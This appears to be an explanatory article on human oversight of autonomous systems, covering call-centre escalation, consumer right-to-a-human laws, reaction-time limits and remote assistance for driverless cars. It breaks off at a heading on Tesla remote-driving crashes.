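# Human control of autonomous systems in call centres, driving, industrial robots and trading

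## How human control works and how fast people can act

Human control of autonomous systems means that people direct, check, correct or stop machines that otherwise act by themselves. It is older than artificial intelligence. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it from the valves and switches of steam engines to the first industrial robots, where engineers set the sequence of movements in advance and operators watched the machine carry it out. Since then, software has taken over more of the decisions and become faster. Customer-service programs, driverless cars, industrial robots and trading programs now act with little or no human approval of each step, though people still work alongside all of them. The time these people have to act ranges from minutes in a call centre to far less than human reaction time on a stock exchange.

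A customer-service system takes in a typed or spoken request, classifies it, and selects a reply or an action such as changing a booking. Each reply takes seconds, but the whole contact lasts minutes because the customer has to read or listen and then answer. The software can also transfer the customer to a human agent, which is known as escalation. Liu and Xu count basic customer support among the low-risk, routine tasks that software may handle with full authority. They want a person to supervise content moderation and shopping recommendations, and to make the decision when surgical robots are used.

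An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged. It sets the car's steering, braking and speed many times a second. A driverless taxi may carry passengers, but nobody sits behind the wheel, and staff at a remote centre respond when the car sends a request for advice. Many privately owned cars have more limited automation, and the driver must stay in the seat and take over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

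An industrial robot moves a tool or a workpiece. In a traditional installation, the software decides very little because an engineer sets the path and the robot repeats it. Newer robots select a grasp or a route using sensor data. An arm travelling at one metre per second covers the length of a human hand in about a fifth of a second. A wrong movement can hurt the people who work nearby, loading parts, clearing jams and repairing equipment.

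A trading program chooses what to buy or sell, at what price, and when to cancel an order. As recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial transactions, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Markets are now almost entirely electronic, and the fastest firms have gone from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths. Programmers, traders and risk managers at the trading firm watch the programs, and the exchange has its own staff. In the fastest trading, none of these people sees an order before the program sends it.

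### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" inconsistently to describe a person's position relative to an autonomous system. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for an approach that lets people intervene in every decision cycle. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use the same phrase for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring program's recommendation. They instead propose a causal test of whether the system produces its output if the person does nothing.

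A person is in the loop if the system's output does not appear unless she acts. Her act is a necessary part of the process, which Baum and Laux call a constitutive role and compare to a gate. She is on the loop if the output appears without her action but she can prevent, change or override it. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

Suppose a program drafts refunds and a clerk must click to release each one. The clerk is in the loop, and if he goes to lunch, no customer gets a refund. Now suppose the program pays each refund after sixty seconds unless the clerk cancels it. He is on the loop, and while he is at lunch every refund goes out, including the mistaken ones. A well-known scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority. Baum and Laux think the step between them is a change in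 kind, and this example supports their view.

Requiring a person to approve each action does not necessarily give better control. A clerk who clicks through three hundred refunds an hour is still causally in the loop, but he checks nothing. Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only for a person on the loop who is prepared and positioned to notice a fault and act on it. They argue that good oversight of this kind may protect people better than routine approval does. A supervisor who watches all day and never intervenes changes none of the outputs, but she would have stopped a bad one, and that is much of what oversight consists in. This is hard to sustain because people lose attention when they only watch, as drivers of partly automated cars do.

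The test applies to each decision separately. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs a person's confirmation for every lane change, chooses its own route unless the person overrules it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. She is neither in nor on the loop for emergency braking, because it happens too fast for her to correct. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" therefore tells its customers little unless it specifies which decision it means.

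### Oversight in real time, afterwards and in advance

People on the loop can act at different moments. In real-time oversight, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once. Their example is a safety operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when she judges it necessary. Baum and Laux also count review as synchronous, but delayed, when a company holds the day's decisions until someone checks the batch in the evening, because the reviewer can still stop a decision before it takes effect.

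Asynchronous oversight happens after the output has taken effect. A reviewer reads logs or audits a sample, and her corrections affect only what the system does next. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a real case for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed the chat logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 students, and had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The project used their feedback to update the model only once, because the lecturer first wanted to establish how good the feedback was. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference. A redesigned interface reduced some of the tedium, but the doubt remained. Eight tutors on one course cannot represent all such work, but their doubt follows from the arrangement itself, because reviewers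 rarely see what their corrections change.

Before a system runs, a person can also set limits on what it may do, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. The person in their example cannot correct an emergency stop, but she may be able to adjust beforehand how sensitive the trigger is or at what distance it acts. Engineers also constrain a product's later behaviour when they design it. Baum and Laux treat setting limits as oversight rather than design when it concerns a live system in a particular setting, and someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits.

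Only real-time oversight lets a person intervene in time to protect a particular customer, car or order. Review and advance limits apply to the process as a whole, so a single bad decision can get past both, but neither requires the person to be faster than the machine.

### Response time and time to harm

Real-time oversight works only if the response time is shorter than the time to harm. Both start at the first sign of trouble. The response time ends when a person's intervention takes effect, and the time to harm ends when damage is done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, divides the response into four steps, in which people detect, understand, decide and intervene. For remote machines, it helps to split the last step into sending the command and waiting for it to work.

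Take the operator at the warehouse dashboard. She has to notice that one robot has left its lane. She has to understand why, since a robot with a faulty sensor and a robot going round a spill look much alike on a screen. She decides to stop it. The command travels over the network, and the robot then needs time to brake. Write N, U, D, T and E for the time that noticing, understanding, deciding, transmitting and taking effect require, and H for the time to harm. Her intervention prevents the damage if

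N + U + D + T + E < H.

Suppose an operator takes two seconds to notice a robot's fault, three to understand it and one to decide what to do, and that the network adds a tenth of a second and the brakes half a second. The total is 6.6 seconds, so she can stop the robot if it is ten seconds from hitting a shelf, but not if it is four seconds away. Doubling the network's speed would save her a twentieth of a second, whereas an alarm that identifies the fault might save two or three seconds.

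The sum is a cautious estimate because the steps can overlap. A person may press a stop button before understanding the problem, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that automatic limits can also act on a warning signal before people have worked out what is wrong. Harm is often gradual. Someone who stops a faulty refund program after an hour prevents further losses, but customers already have the money it sent them. In such cases, the condition applies separately to each further piece of damage.

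Designers can also lengthen the time to harm, so that people need not respond as quickly. Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how quickly their remote staff respond. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, a company that runs driverless trucks, but gave no figure. He wrote that the truck should be safe even if nobody answers its request, because it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Where that works, a slow answer only causes a delay.

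People need time to control a system, but time alone is not enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: an effective overseer has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise the risk, has self-control (is not exhausted or drunk, for example) and intends to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds questions about whether the intervention is available in the situation, whether it addresses the risk and what drawbacks it has. Having ten seconds to act doesn't help an operator who has no stop button, or one who hesitates because every false alarm halts the warehouse.

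### How fast people react

Psychologists have measured the quickest version of this sequence since the nineteenth century. In a test of simple reaction time, a person makes a single response to a signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting about 18 milliseconds of delay from the screen and mouse. The corrected mean for people aged 18 to 24 was 200 milliseconds. The researchers estimate that detecting the pattern took about 131 milliseconds. People react slightly faster to sounds than to images. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, healthy volunteers had a median reaction time of 209 milliseconds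 to a sound and 250 to a visual signal.

People take more than twice as long to react when they have to choose between responses. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) showed coloured letters to 1,466 adults from the same group of volunteers, and asked them to press one button for a blue P and the other for an orange P or an F of either colour. The mean reaction time rose to 550 milliseconds, including about 319 to tell the letters apart and select the button. People in the youngest group took about 470 milliseconds and those in the oldest about 590. Participants pressed the wrong button 6.5% of the time, but the test sped up as they succeeded, so the pace may account for some of those errors.

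These figures are close to the minimum because the volunteers knew that another letter was coming within seconds, had the mouse in hand and had two possible answers. A supervisor normally has none of these advantages.

Even the minimum reaction times matter on a road. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 14 metres each second, so it covers 3 metres during a simple reaction and nearly 8 during a choice between two buttons. Controlling the car from a distance adds a signal delay. In its letter to Markey, May Mobility put this delay at 100 to 140 milliseconds between its driverless vehicles and its staff in Michigan. Nuro, another of the seven companies, gave a total delay of "just a few hundred milliseconds". If a remote operator could brake the car directly, which May Mobility does not allow, the car would travel about 11 metres before the brakes began to act. This assumes 120 milliseconds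 for the picture to arrive, 550 for the choice and another 120 for the command to return.

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, leaves collision avoidance to the car. The company wrote in its reply to Senator Markey that advice from its staff reaches the vehicle in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving in the meantime. There is no common standard for acceptable delay, and Markey's office (2026) concluded from the companies' replies that each sets its own threshold.

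On a stock exchange, people are too slow by several orders of magnitude to control individual orders in a race. Firms race to trade on the same news, and Aquilina and colleagues found that in the most common case the winner's message beats the first loser's by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A simple human reaction takes 200 milliseconds, which is 20,000 to 40,000 times as long. A trader would also have to choose a response, which takes 550 milliseconds, or 55,000 to 110,000 times the winning margin. Waiting for a person to approve such an order would destroy the speed it depends on, and nobody can correct it in real time.

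### Four measures of what people still do

Companies and journalists most readily measure how much human involvement remains in a running system by counting interventions per unit of work, such as per mile, per customer contact or per shift. The resulting rate depends on what counts as an intervention. In the letter that opened his inquiry, Senator Markey's office compared two accounts of Waymo. The company had publicly reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, or one in roughly 29,000 miles. A former remote operator reportedly said he had to disengage the system and step in around 30 times a day. The office called the reason for the discrepancy unclear, but the company and the operator may have been counting different events. Counting requests for help would give yet another rate, because Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of theirs before a person has answered.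 None of the seven companies told Markey how often its remote staff intervene, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This ratio describes staffing. The assistants wait for requests and do not monitor particular cars, and some of the fleet will be parked or charging. If each assistant handles one request at a time, a queue forms when more than about 70 cars need help at once.

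Call centres more often report the share of tasks finished without a person, usually as the containment rate, which is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human agent. This rate counts customers who hang up in frustration the same as those whose problems the software solved.

The remaining measure is the person's authority, which is described in words more than in numbers. Aurora's staff may only advise the truck. Tesla's staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a stopped or nearly stopped car and move it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the company's letter to Markey. Two firms could therefore have the same number of interventions per mile but count very different actions as interventions.

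A low intervention rate may mean that a system is capable, or equally that it fails to transfer requests it can't handle. Suppose that two companies each put 1,000 customer requests through an automated system, and each system transfers 10 customers to a person. Both systems have an intervention rate of 1%, even if one resolved the remaining 990 requests and the other left many of them unresolved.

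| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests the software cannot handle | 10 | 50 |
| Requests transferred to a person | 10 | 10 |
| Requests answered wrongly, with no person involved | 0 | 40 |
| Intervention rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share finished without a person | 99% | 99% |

Company A's software recognises every case it can't handle. Company B's recognises only one in five of these cases and gives wrong answers in the rest. Both companies have the same intervention rate and the same share of contacts finished without a person. If each employs one agent, they also have the same number of machines per person. To tell the companies apart, someone has to check the contacts that no person handled. An auditor who checked 100 of those 990 at random would expect to find about four wrong answers at Company B and would have less than a 2% chance of finding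 none.

The intervention rate, however, does not include the auditor's hours. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that people may take over from robots less often but spend more time on demonstrations, corrections, audits and approvals, so that total oversight increases.

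## When a call-centre system hands a customer to a person

Suppose a railway company has charged a passenger twice for a €60 ticket, and she opens the chat window on its website to get her money back. The program scores how well her message fits each kind of request it can handle, such as a refund, a changed booking or a lost bag. It asks for her booking number and sends a code to her phone to confirm who she is. It looks up her account and finds one ticket and two payments. The company allows the program to refund duplicate payments of up to €100, so the program instructs the payment system to return the €60 and tells her when to expect it. If she confirms that she needs nothing else, or stops replying, the program closes the case.

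When a call-centre system issues a refund on its own, no employee has approved it and probably nobody is watching. A warehouse robot's supervisor can see trouble on a dashboard and step in, but a call-centre agent usually learns of a customer's problem only when the software transfers the call. Human control of a single contact therefore depends on the software starting a transfer or at least letting the customer start one.

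### What triggers a transfer

The most obvious trigger is a request from the customer, who types "agent" or tells the phone system that she wants a person. The software then puts her through, perhaps after a wait in a queue. Some programs first ask for a reason or offer another automated answer. Monlex, in its advice to Spanish hotel groups, recommends that customers should be able to switch to a person at any point, including the start. Dhwani Soni, a product manager at the call-centre software company 8x8, proposes a looser standard in Contact Center Pipeline's *Your Bot Just Became a Legal Problem*. She says a customer should need no more than two steps to reach a person after the automation fails.

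Low confidence is another reason to transfer a customer. If the passenger writes "you've taken my money again", she may mean a duplicate payment or the renewal of a railcard, and the scores for the two meanings will be close. The program can ask her which she means, and should transfer her if her reply doesn't make it clear.

The company has to choose how confident the program must be before it acts alone. Suppose an agent's time costs €6 per contact and a wrong answer costs the company €60 on average, in repeat calls, compensation and lost custom. If agents rarely make mistakes, a transfer is worthwhile whenever the program is less than 90% sure, because the chance of a wrong answer multiplied by €60 is then more than €6. If a wrong answer costs €600, the program needs to be 99% sure.

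This calculation can set the confidence threshold for handing over a call too low for the customer, because it uses the company's costs, and a customer who quietly gives up may cost the company very little. It also assumes that the program's confidence score matches its accuracy. If the program gives a wrong answer a score of 97%, the customer will get that answer at any threshold below 97%.

The program also has to transfer the customer when an action needs permission. If the duplicate payment had been €600, the program could have prepared the refund but not sent it, because the amount would have been over a limit the company had set in advance. An agent would check the two payments and release the money. She would be in the loop for the refund, though the software had done all the earlier work.

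Finally, the program may detect a conflict, such as when the passenger insists that she paid twice but the account shows one payment. Her bank may have reserved the money without transferring it, or the company's records may be wrong. The program cannot find out by rereading the account, but an agent can ask the payments department or make an exception. Two company documents can also conflict, for example if one allows refunds for 30 days and the other for 90. The program can escalate this conflict only if it compares the documents.

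A conversation can fail without setting off any of these triggers. Soni describes automated phone systems that repeat the same menu while the customer spends nine minutes without making progress. Designers can count failed attempts and transfer the customer after the second or third, but she says most systems are built mainly to keep contacts away from staff and do little to detect their failures.

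### What the agent needs to know

An agent who takes over should receive the customer's identity and whether the program has verified it, the account and booking, the conversation so far, and the reason for the transfer. The agent also needs a list of the actions the program has already taken, since without it she might repeat a refund. Soni gives a similar list, which includes what the program told the customer, what the customer tried and where the attempt failed.

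This information helps the agent work out what is wrong more quickly. Without it, the customer has to repeat everything. Many systems send the agent a short summary written by a language model, which is quicker to read than the full conversation but can contain mistakes. If the program misread the customer's request, its summary will probably repeat the error, so the agent needs the conversation as well.

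The transferred contacts are also harder than average, because the software handles the routine ones. Soni describes them as more complex and more emotionally charged. This affects how many staff a company can do without. Suppose 1,000 contacts take agents an average of six minutes each, or 100 hours in total. The software then takes over the 700 easiest, which took an average of four minutes each. The remaining 300 take almost eleven minutes each, or about 53 hours, so automating 70% of the contacts removes only 47% of the agents' work.

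### Containment and resolution

The containment rate, also called the deflection rate, rises even when a customer gives up and leaves, as *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* points out. Its publisher, Unless, sells customer-service software, so it has no obvious reason to criticise the industry's favourite measure.

In a hypothetical day of 1,000 contacts, 700 end without an agent and 300 reach one. Of the 700, the software solves 520. Another 70 customers receive a wrong answer and believe it. The remaining 110 give up, 40 after an answer that did not help and 70 before getting any answer. The agents solve 270 of the 300 contacts that reach them. A company could describe this day with any of the following figures.

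| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Resolved by software, if any customer who leaves after an answer counts as satisfied | 630 of 1,000 | 63% |
| Resolved by software, after a check of each case | 520 of 1,000 | 52% |
| Resolved by software, as a share of the contacts it kept | 520 of 700 | 74% |
| Resolved by software or by an agent | 790 of 1,000 | 79% |

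Now suppose the company hides the button for reaching an agent, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have used it never find it. The software solves 40 of their problems, and the other 60 customers give up. Containment rises from 70% to 80%, but agents would have solved 90 of those 100 problems, so the share of all problems solved falls from 79% to 74%. A manager who looked only at containment would think the service had improved.

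Published figures are ambiguous in the same way. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software and uses it on its own help site, said with its results in February 2025 that the software had handled 380,000 conversations there. It claimed that the software resolved 84% of them and that only 2% needed a person. By those figures, the software neither resolved nor escalated the other 14%.

Intercom, another vendor, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. By the end of 2025 it advertised an average resolution rate of about two-thirds for its program, Fin. Intercom charges its clients for each resolution, so this generous definition increases its revenue. Many customers who leave without replying will have got what they came for, but Intercom cannot tell how many from their silence alone.

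Customers have reported much lower rates. In a survey that the research firm Gartner published in August 2024, they said that self-service had fully resolved only 14% of their problems. That figure includes websites and phone menus as well as chatbots, and it is too old to describe current software because it predates most of the programs that can issue refunds or change bookings. But it does suggest that vendors and customers would report considerably different rates even for the same contacts.

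In the best-known field study, a person handles every message rather than taking over from the system. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examined 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced a program that suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. With the program, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. This is good evidence that the software makes agents faster, but it doesn't show how many contacts would end well without an agent.

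### What companies and customers want

Companies have good reason to automate customer service, since a program can answer at any hour and talk to thousands of customers at once when a storm cancels flights. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes, compared with eleven before, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna did not publish the data behind these figures. The fall in repeat enquiries is the most useful figure, because customers who get a wrong answer often come back.

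People don't always give good service either. The preamble to a customer service law that Spain's parliament passed in 2025 describes customers who had to call repeatedly and reached staff who sometimes lacked training and contradicted one another. A well-built program at least gives the same answer to every customer who asks the same question, even when that answer is wrong.

Customers seem to accept the software as long as they can reach a person instead. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, including consumers and people who deal with suppliers for their employer. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, and 87% said that companies using it must offer a way to reach a human agent. Those unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their mind. Of those who already use generative AI, 58%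 had used it to complete a task for them.

With a random sample of that size, the 87% would be accurate to within about one percentage point. But Gartner does not say how it recruited the participants or which countries they live in, and an unrepresentative sample could shift the result by far more. Participants also gave up nothing by calling the option essential. They may rarely use it, and the survey does not measure how often customers ask for a person or how many would pay more for a company that always provides one. Gartner sells advice to customer-service managers, but its advice here, not to force every customer to start with the AI, is unlikely to please software vendors.

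*Most CX Practitioners Agree* (March, 2025) reports that 61% of people working in the industry who answered a survey by the trade publication CX Today also thought governments should guarantee a right to speak to a person. Yet 43% would completely trust an autonomous program with their customers, while 36% would do so only with a proper escalation strategy. March does not give the number of participants, so the difference between 43% and 36% may mean little.

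Most of the complaints are about unusual problems. A listener told the Irish radio station Newstalk that chatbots tend to fail "once you start getting complicated or outside of the norm", Wilson reports in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*. This is one anecdote, but it fits how these systems work. They do best on requests that many earlier customers have made, and a customer with a rare problem most needs someone who can depart from the usual procedure.

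### Staffing reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna had stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink while it promoted its assistant as a replacement for hundreds of agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting customer-service staff who could work remotely and choose their hours, so that customers could always choose to speak to a person.

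Klarna added people without reducing the software's share of the work. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 in the original announcement, and had saved $60 million. Many commentators took the change as an admission that the software had failed, which goes too far. Klarna had changed its mind about the customers whom the software served badly, who may be a small share of the total but can badly damage a brand.

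In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice program, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It conceded that it had not properly considered all the relevant circumstances and that the jobs were not redundant. The employees could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

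The bank and the union may both have counted correctly. A program can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises for other reasons, or while some of those customers call back. Staffing depends on how many hours of work still reach the agents, and the bank evidently got that wrong. Two reversals are too few to establish a trend. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 and moved some of those affected into sales and other work.

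### Air Canada and the limits of later review

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But it linked to a page on bereavement travel where the airline said it would not reduce the fare after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

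Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won in February 2024 (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a company is responsible for all information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the ruling matters mainly as an example of how a judge may reason.

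None of the usual triggers for a handoff would have helped Moffatt. He had a clear answer and so no reason to ask for a person, nothing suggests that the chatbot treated the answer as doubtful, and it needed no permission to give information. The two statements conflicted, but no part of the system compared them. When people at Air Canada looked at the case later, in February 2023, an employee acknowledged that the chatbot's words had been misleading and said that the airline would update it. That review could protect other bereaved travellers, but Moffatt had already spent the money, and he needed another year and a tribunal to get part of it back.

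Review after a conversation works well for mistakes that a payment or a changed record can reverse. If the railway program refuses a refund that the customer is owed, a reviewer can send the money a week later, and the customer has lost little beyond the wait. Recovering money that the program paid out by mistake is harder. No later correction can undo a missed flight, an expired deadline or the disclosure of one customer's address to another.

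A reviewer also has to find the mistake. Complaints lead her to customers who know something went wrong, but not to the 70 people in the earlier example who believed a wrong answer, or to most of those who gave up. A random sample can include both of these missing groups. Even then, a fluent and polite conversation may look fine until she checks the answer against the company's policy, as a reviewer of Moffatt's chat would have had to do.

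### The right to reach a person

Some legislators have set rules for escalation rather than leaving them entirely to companies. Spain's law is the broadest considered here. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025) covers providers of basic services, such as water, energy, passenger transport and post. It also covers any other consumer business or group that had at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets in the previous year. Companies may use AI, but they must connect customers to a person on request. The company bears the burden of proving that it complied.

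A customer who asks for a person by phone should reach one within three minutes in at least 95% of cases, according to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026). If the agent's help is unsatisfactory, the customer can ask for a supervisor. The three-minute target limits waiting time, which the containment rate does not measure. However, up to one request in twenty has no fixed limit, and a company can meet the target with agents who answer quickly but lack the authority to fix anything. Banks and telecommunications firms follow their own sector's rules first, and the law that sets this target applies only to matters those rules don't cover.

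The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt their services (KPMG, 2026). The preamble in the official gazette mentions six months, but this seems to be left over from an earlier draft, since the Congreso de los Diputados recorded a Senate amendment that changed the reference to twelve. T&L (2026) told its clients that every company, whatever its size, already has to answer complaints within fifteen days. Spanish customers will therefore have a right to a person during the contact and a deadline for review after it.

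The European Union has no equivalent rule for all sectors. The European Commission identified this gap in its October 2024 review of consumer law, the Digital Fairness Fitness Check. However, EU rules on consumer credit and on financial services sold at a distance entitle customers to human intervention when they deal with a chatbot, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. Data-protection law also gives people a right to human review of certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In July 2026 Wilson reported that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing an EU right to human help. His article describes it as a right for shoppers, but it is probably the rule on financial services, given the department responsible.

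Lawyers and vendors disagree about how far general consumer law already requires human contact. Online sellers must give customers a way to contact them quickly and communicate efficiently. Inside Privacy concludes that a chatbot can supplement human contact but cannot replace it. The vendor Unless reads the EU Court of Justice as allowing a chatbot to meet the duty under one condition. The Commission found a gap, which suggests that customers cannot safely rely on the stricter reading.

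On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to close the gap, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 25 would oblige traders to let customers communicate with a person on request "when other means are not effective", according to techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the right would apply to problems in an ongoing contract, so it apparently would not cover someone with a question before buying. It is weaker than the Spanish right in another respect too, because a Spanish customer only has to ask, whereas a company elsewhere in the EU could argue that its chatbot was effective.

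According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law, and the rules would apply only twelve months after the law enters into force.

California has a law in force, but it covers only food delivery platforms. Under the California Legislature's *AB 578*, a platform may use an automated system to handle complaints, but it must promptly connect the customer with a person if the system cannot address the problem. It must also give a full refund if the order never arrives or the wrong one does, unless it determines that the customer was responsible. Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* adds that the refund must go to the original form of payment, not be given as credit in the app.

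The law passed in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 578* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version listed Uber among the supporters and the trade association TechNet among the opponents. Like the EU proposal, the law lets a company try its software first, so the customer's access to a person depends on somebody recognising that the software has failed. If the software gives a wrong answer and records the problem as solved, the customer has to dispute that before she can reach a person.

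The US Congress has considered a broader right. The Keep Call Centers in America bill would require companies to tell customers at the start of a contact that they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them immediately to a person in the United States if they ask, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). Companies would have to certify every year that they comply. The bill also aims to protect American jobs. Employers who move call-centre work abroad would have to notify the government 120 days in advance and would generally lose access to certain federal funding.

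Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced a bill on 29 July 2025 that would give customers a right to reach a person and require that person to be in the United States. The Senate referred it to committee the same day, according to the U.S. Congress' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), and PolicySoup's tracking page of the same name still listed it there in June 2026. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that industry analysts warned the bill could create more problems than it solves. The location requirement would certainly make the right more expensive to provide, and a customer who wants a refund may not care where the agent is.

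## How remote staff help driverless cars

A driverless car, like a call-centre program, can request help from a person when it meets something unusual. A call-centre agent then takes over the customer's problem, but a driverless car's remote helper usually supplies information or suggests a route while the car keeps doing all the driving. This is called remote assistance. In remote driving, a person elsewhere controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. Of the seven US companies that answered Senator Markey's questions in 2026, only Tesla said that its staff may take direct control of a car, although Waymo has a tool that comes close.

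### One request from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a hotel's pick-up area and detects cones across its usual lane. Motional described a similar case in its letter to Markey. The car classifies the traffic controls as unusual, stops safely, and sends the company's assistance centre in Las Vegas a request with information about the scene and a plan for getting past the cones.

Other vehicles request help for other reasons. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks may request it at an unusual road closure. May Mobility's staff can approve a manoeuvre outside a car's set of approved driving behaviours. Waymo's cars may request advice even when they could proceed with confidence. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as those for Waymo's staff to check whether a cabin is empty or dirty. Tesla's staff also talk to passengers who call for help.

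The reasons cars need remote help change as the software improves. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. Without the totals, these percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

Waymo's software passes each request for help to an available assistant with the right certification. Tesla's operators watch a queue and connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. Staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

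Zoox wrote that its remote staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned next move. Motional's staff can see the view from the outside cameras and sensors but have no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin. Showing the planned move makes a remote assistant's job much easier. If the software has already drawn a path through a hotel forecourt, for example, she only has to judge whether it is acceptable instead of working one out herself.

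In Motional's example, the assistant can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. She can also tell the car to stop while she assesses the scene. Tesla's staff can change the destination, unlock the doors, restart the computer or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

The automated driving system then compares the remote assistant's suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay the suggestion. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a video in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, then rejoined the road at the assistant's suggestion. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional leaves the car stopped and may send an employee to it.

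Whether a remote assistant is in the loop depends on the request. If a Motional car waits at traffic cones until the assistant approves a plan, she is in the loop for that manoeuvre. But Waymo's cars resolve many of their requests before an assistant answers, so she has no effect on those.

### Remote driving at Tesla and Waymo

Tesla allows remote driving, at up to 10 mph, only in rare cases when advice and short commands have failed. The car's software grants access only after checking the connection and the car's condition. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, remote driving avoids having to wait for an employee or the emergency services to move the car. This is useful when a stranded car is blocking a street.

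Waymo's tool is more limited. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee in the US can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

The speed limit matters because remote control involves a delay. Suppose 0.8 seconds pass between an obstacle coming into view and the operator's braking command reaching the car, close to the total in the earlier remote braking example. In that time, a car would travel 3.6 metres at 10 mph, compared with about 0.7 metres at 2 mph.

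### Tesla's five remote-driving crashes

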